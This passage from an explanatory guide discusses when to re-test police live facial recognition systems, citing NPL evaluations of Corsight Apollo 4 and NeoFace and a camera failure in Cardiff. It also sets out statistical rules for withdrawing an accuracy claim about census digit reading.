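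A police force that changes supplier can't assume that the same conditions will cause the most trouble. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Apollo 4 on the same 2022 videos. Like NeoFace, Corsight's software found 89% of volunteers overall, but its worst day was 7 July, when it found 84% and NeoFace found 90%. NeoFace's worst day was 16 July.

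A system should also be re-tested when its cameras change. On a very hot day in Cardiff, the police cameras failed and staff quickly installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. The system then found significantly fewer volunteers until the laboratory changed its settings and ran the video again. In a live operation, the people it missed would already have gone. Other reasons to re-test include a move to a new site, a different mix of users, a larger watchlist or an unexplained rise in refusals.

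### When to withdraw the claim

The census-form claim earlier allowed errors on at most 1% of accepted digits. Suppose the office checks 1,000 random accepted digits each month. If the true error rate is 1%, the office will usually find about ten errors, but sometimes 14 or 15 by chance. It could decide in advance to withdraw the claim if it finds 20 or more in any month. With that rule, it would wrongly withdraw the claim in about 4% of years if the error rate stayed at 1%. If the error rate doubled to 2%, it would withdraw the claim within three months about 90% of the time.

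The office should also withdraw the claim if one age group exceeds its own limit. If all the extra errors come from one scanner, the office can keep a narrower claim that excludes that scanner. If the system reads a digit correctly and a clerk later introduces an error, that error counts against the service as a whole, but not against a claim about the system.

One bizarre mistake is not enough reason to withdraw a claim that allows 1% errors, though someone should find out whether its cause will recur. If the office stops taking random samples, it should also stop making the claim, because it can no longer tell if the claim has become false.
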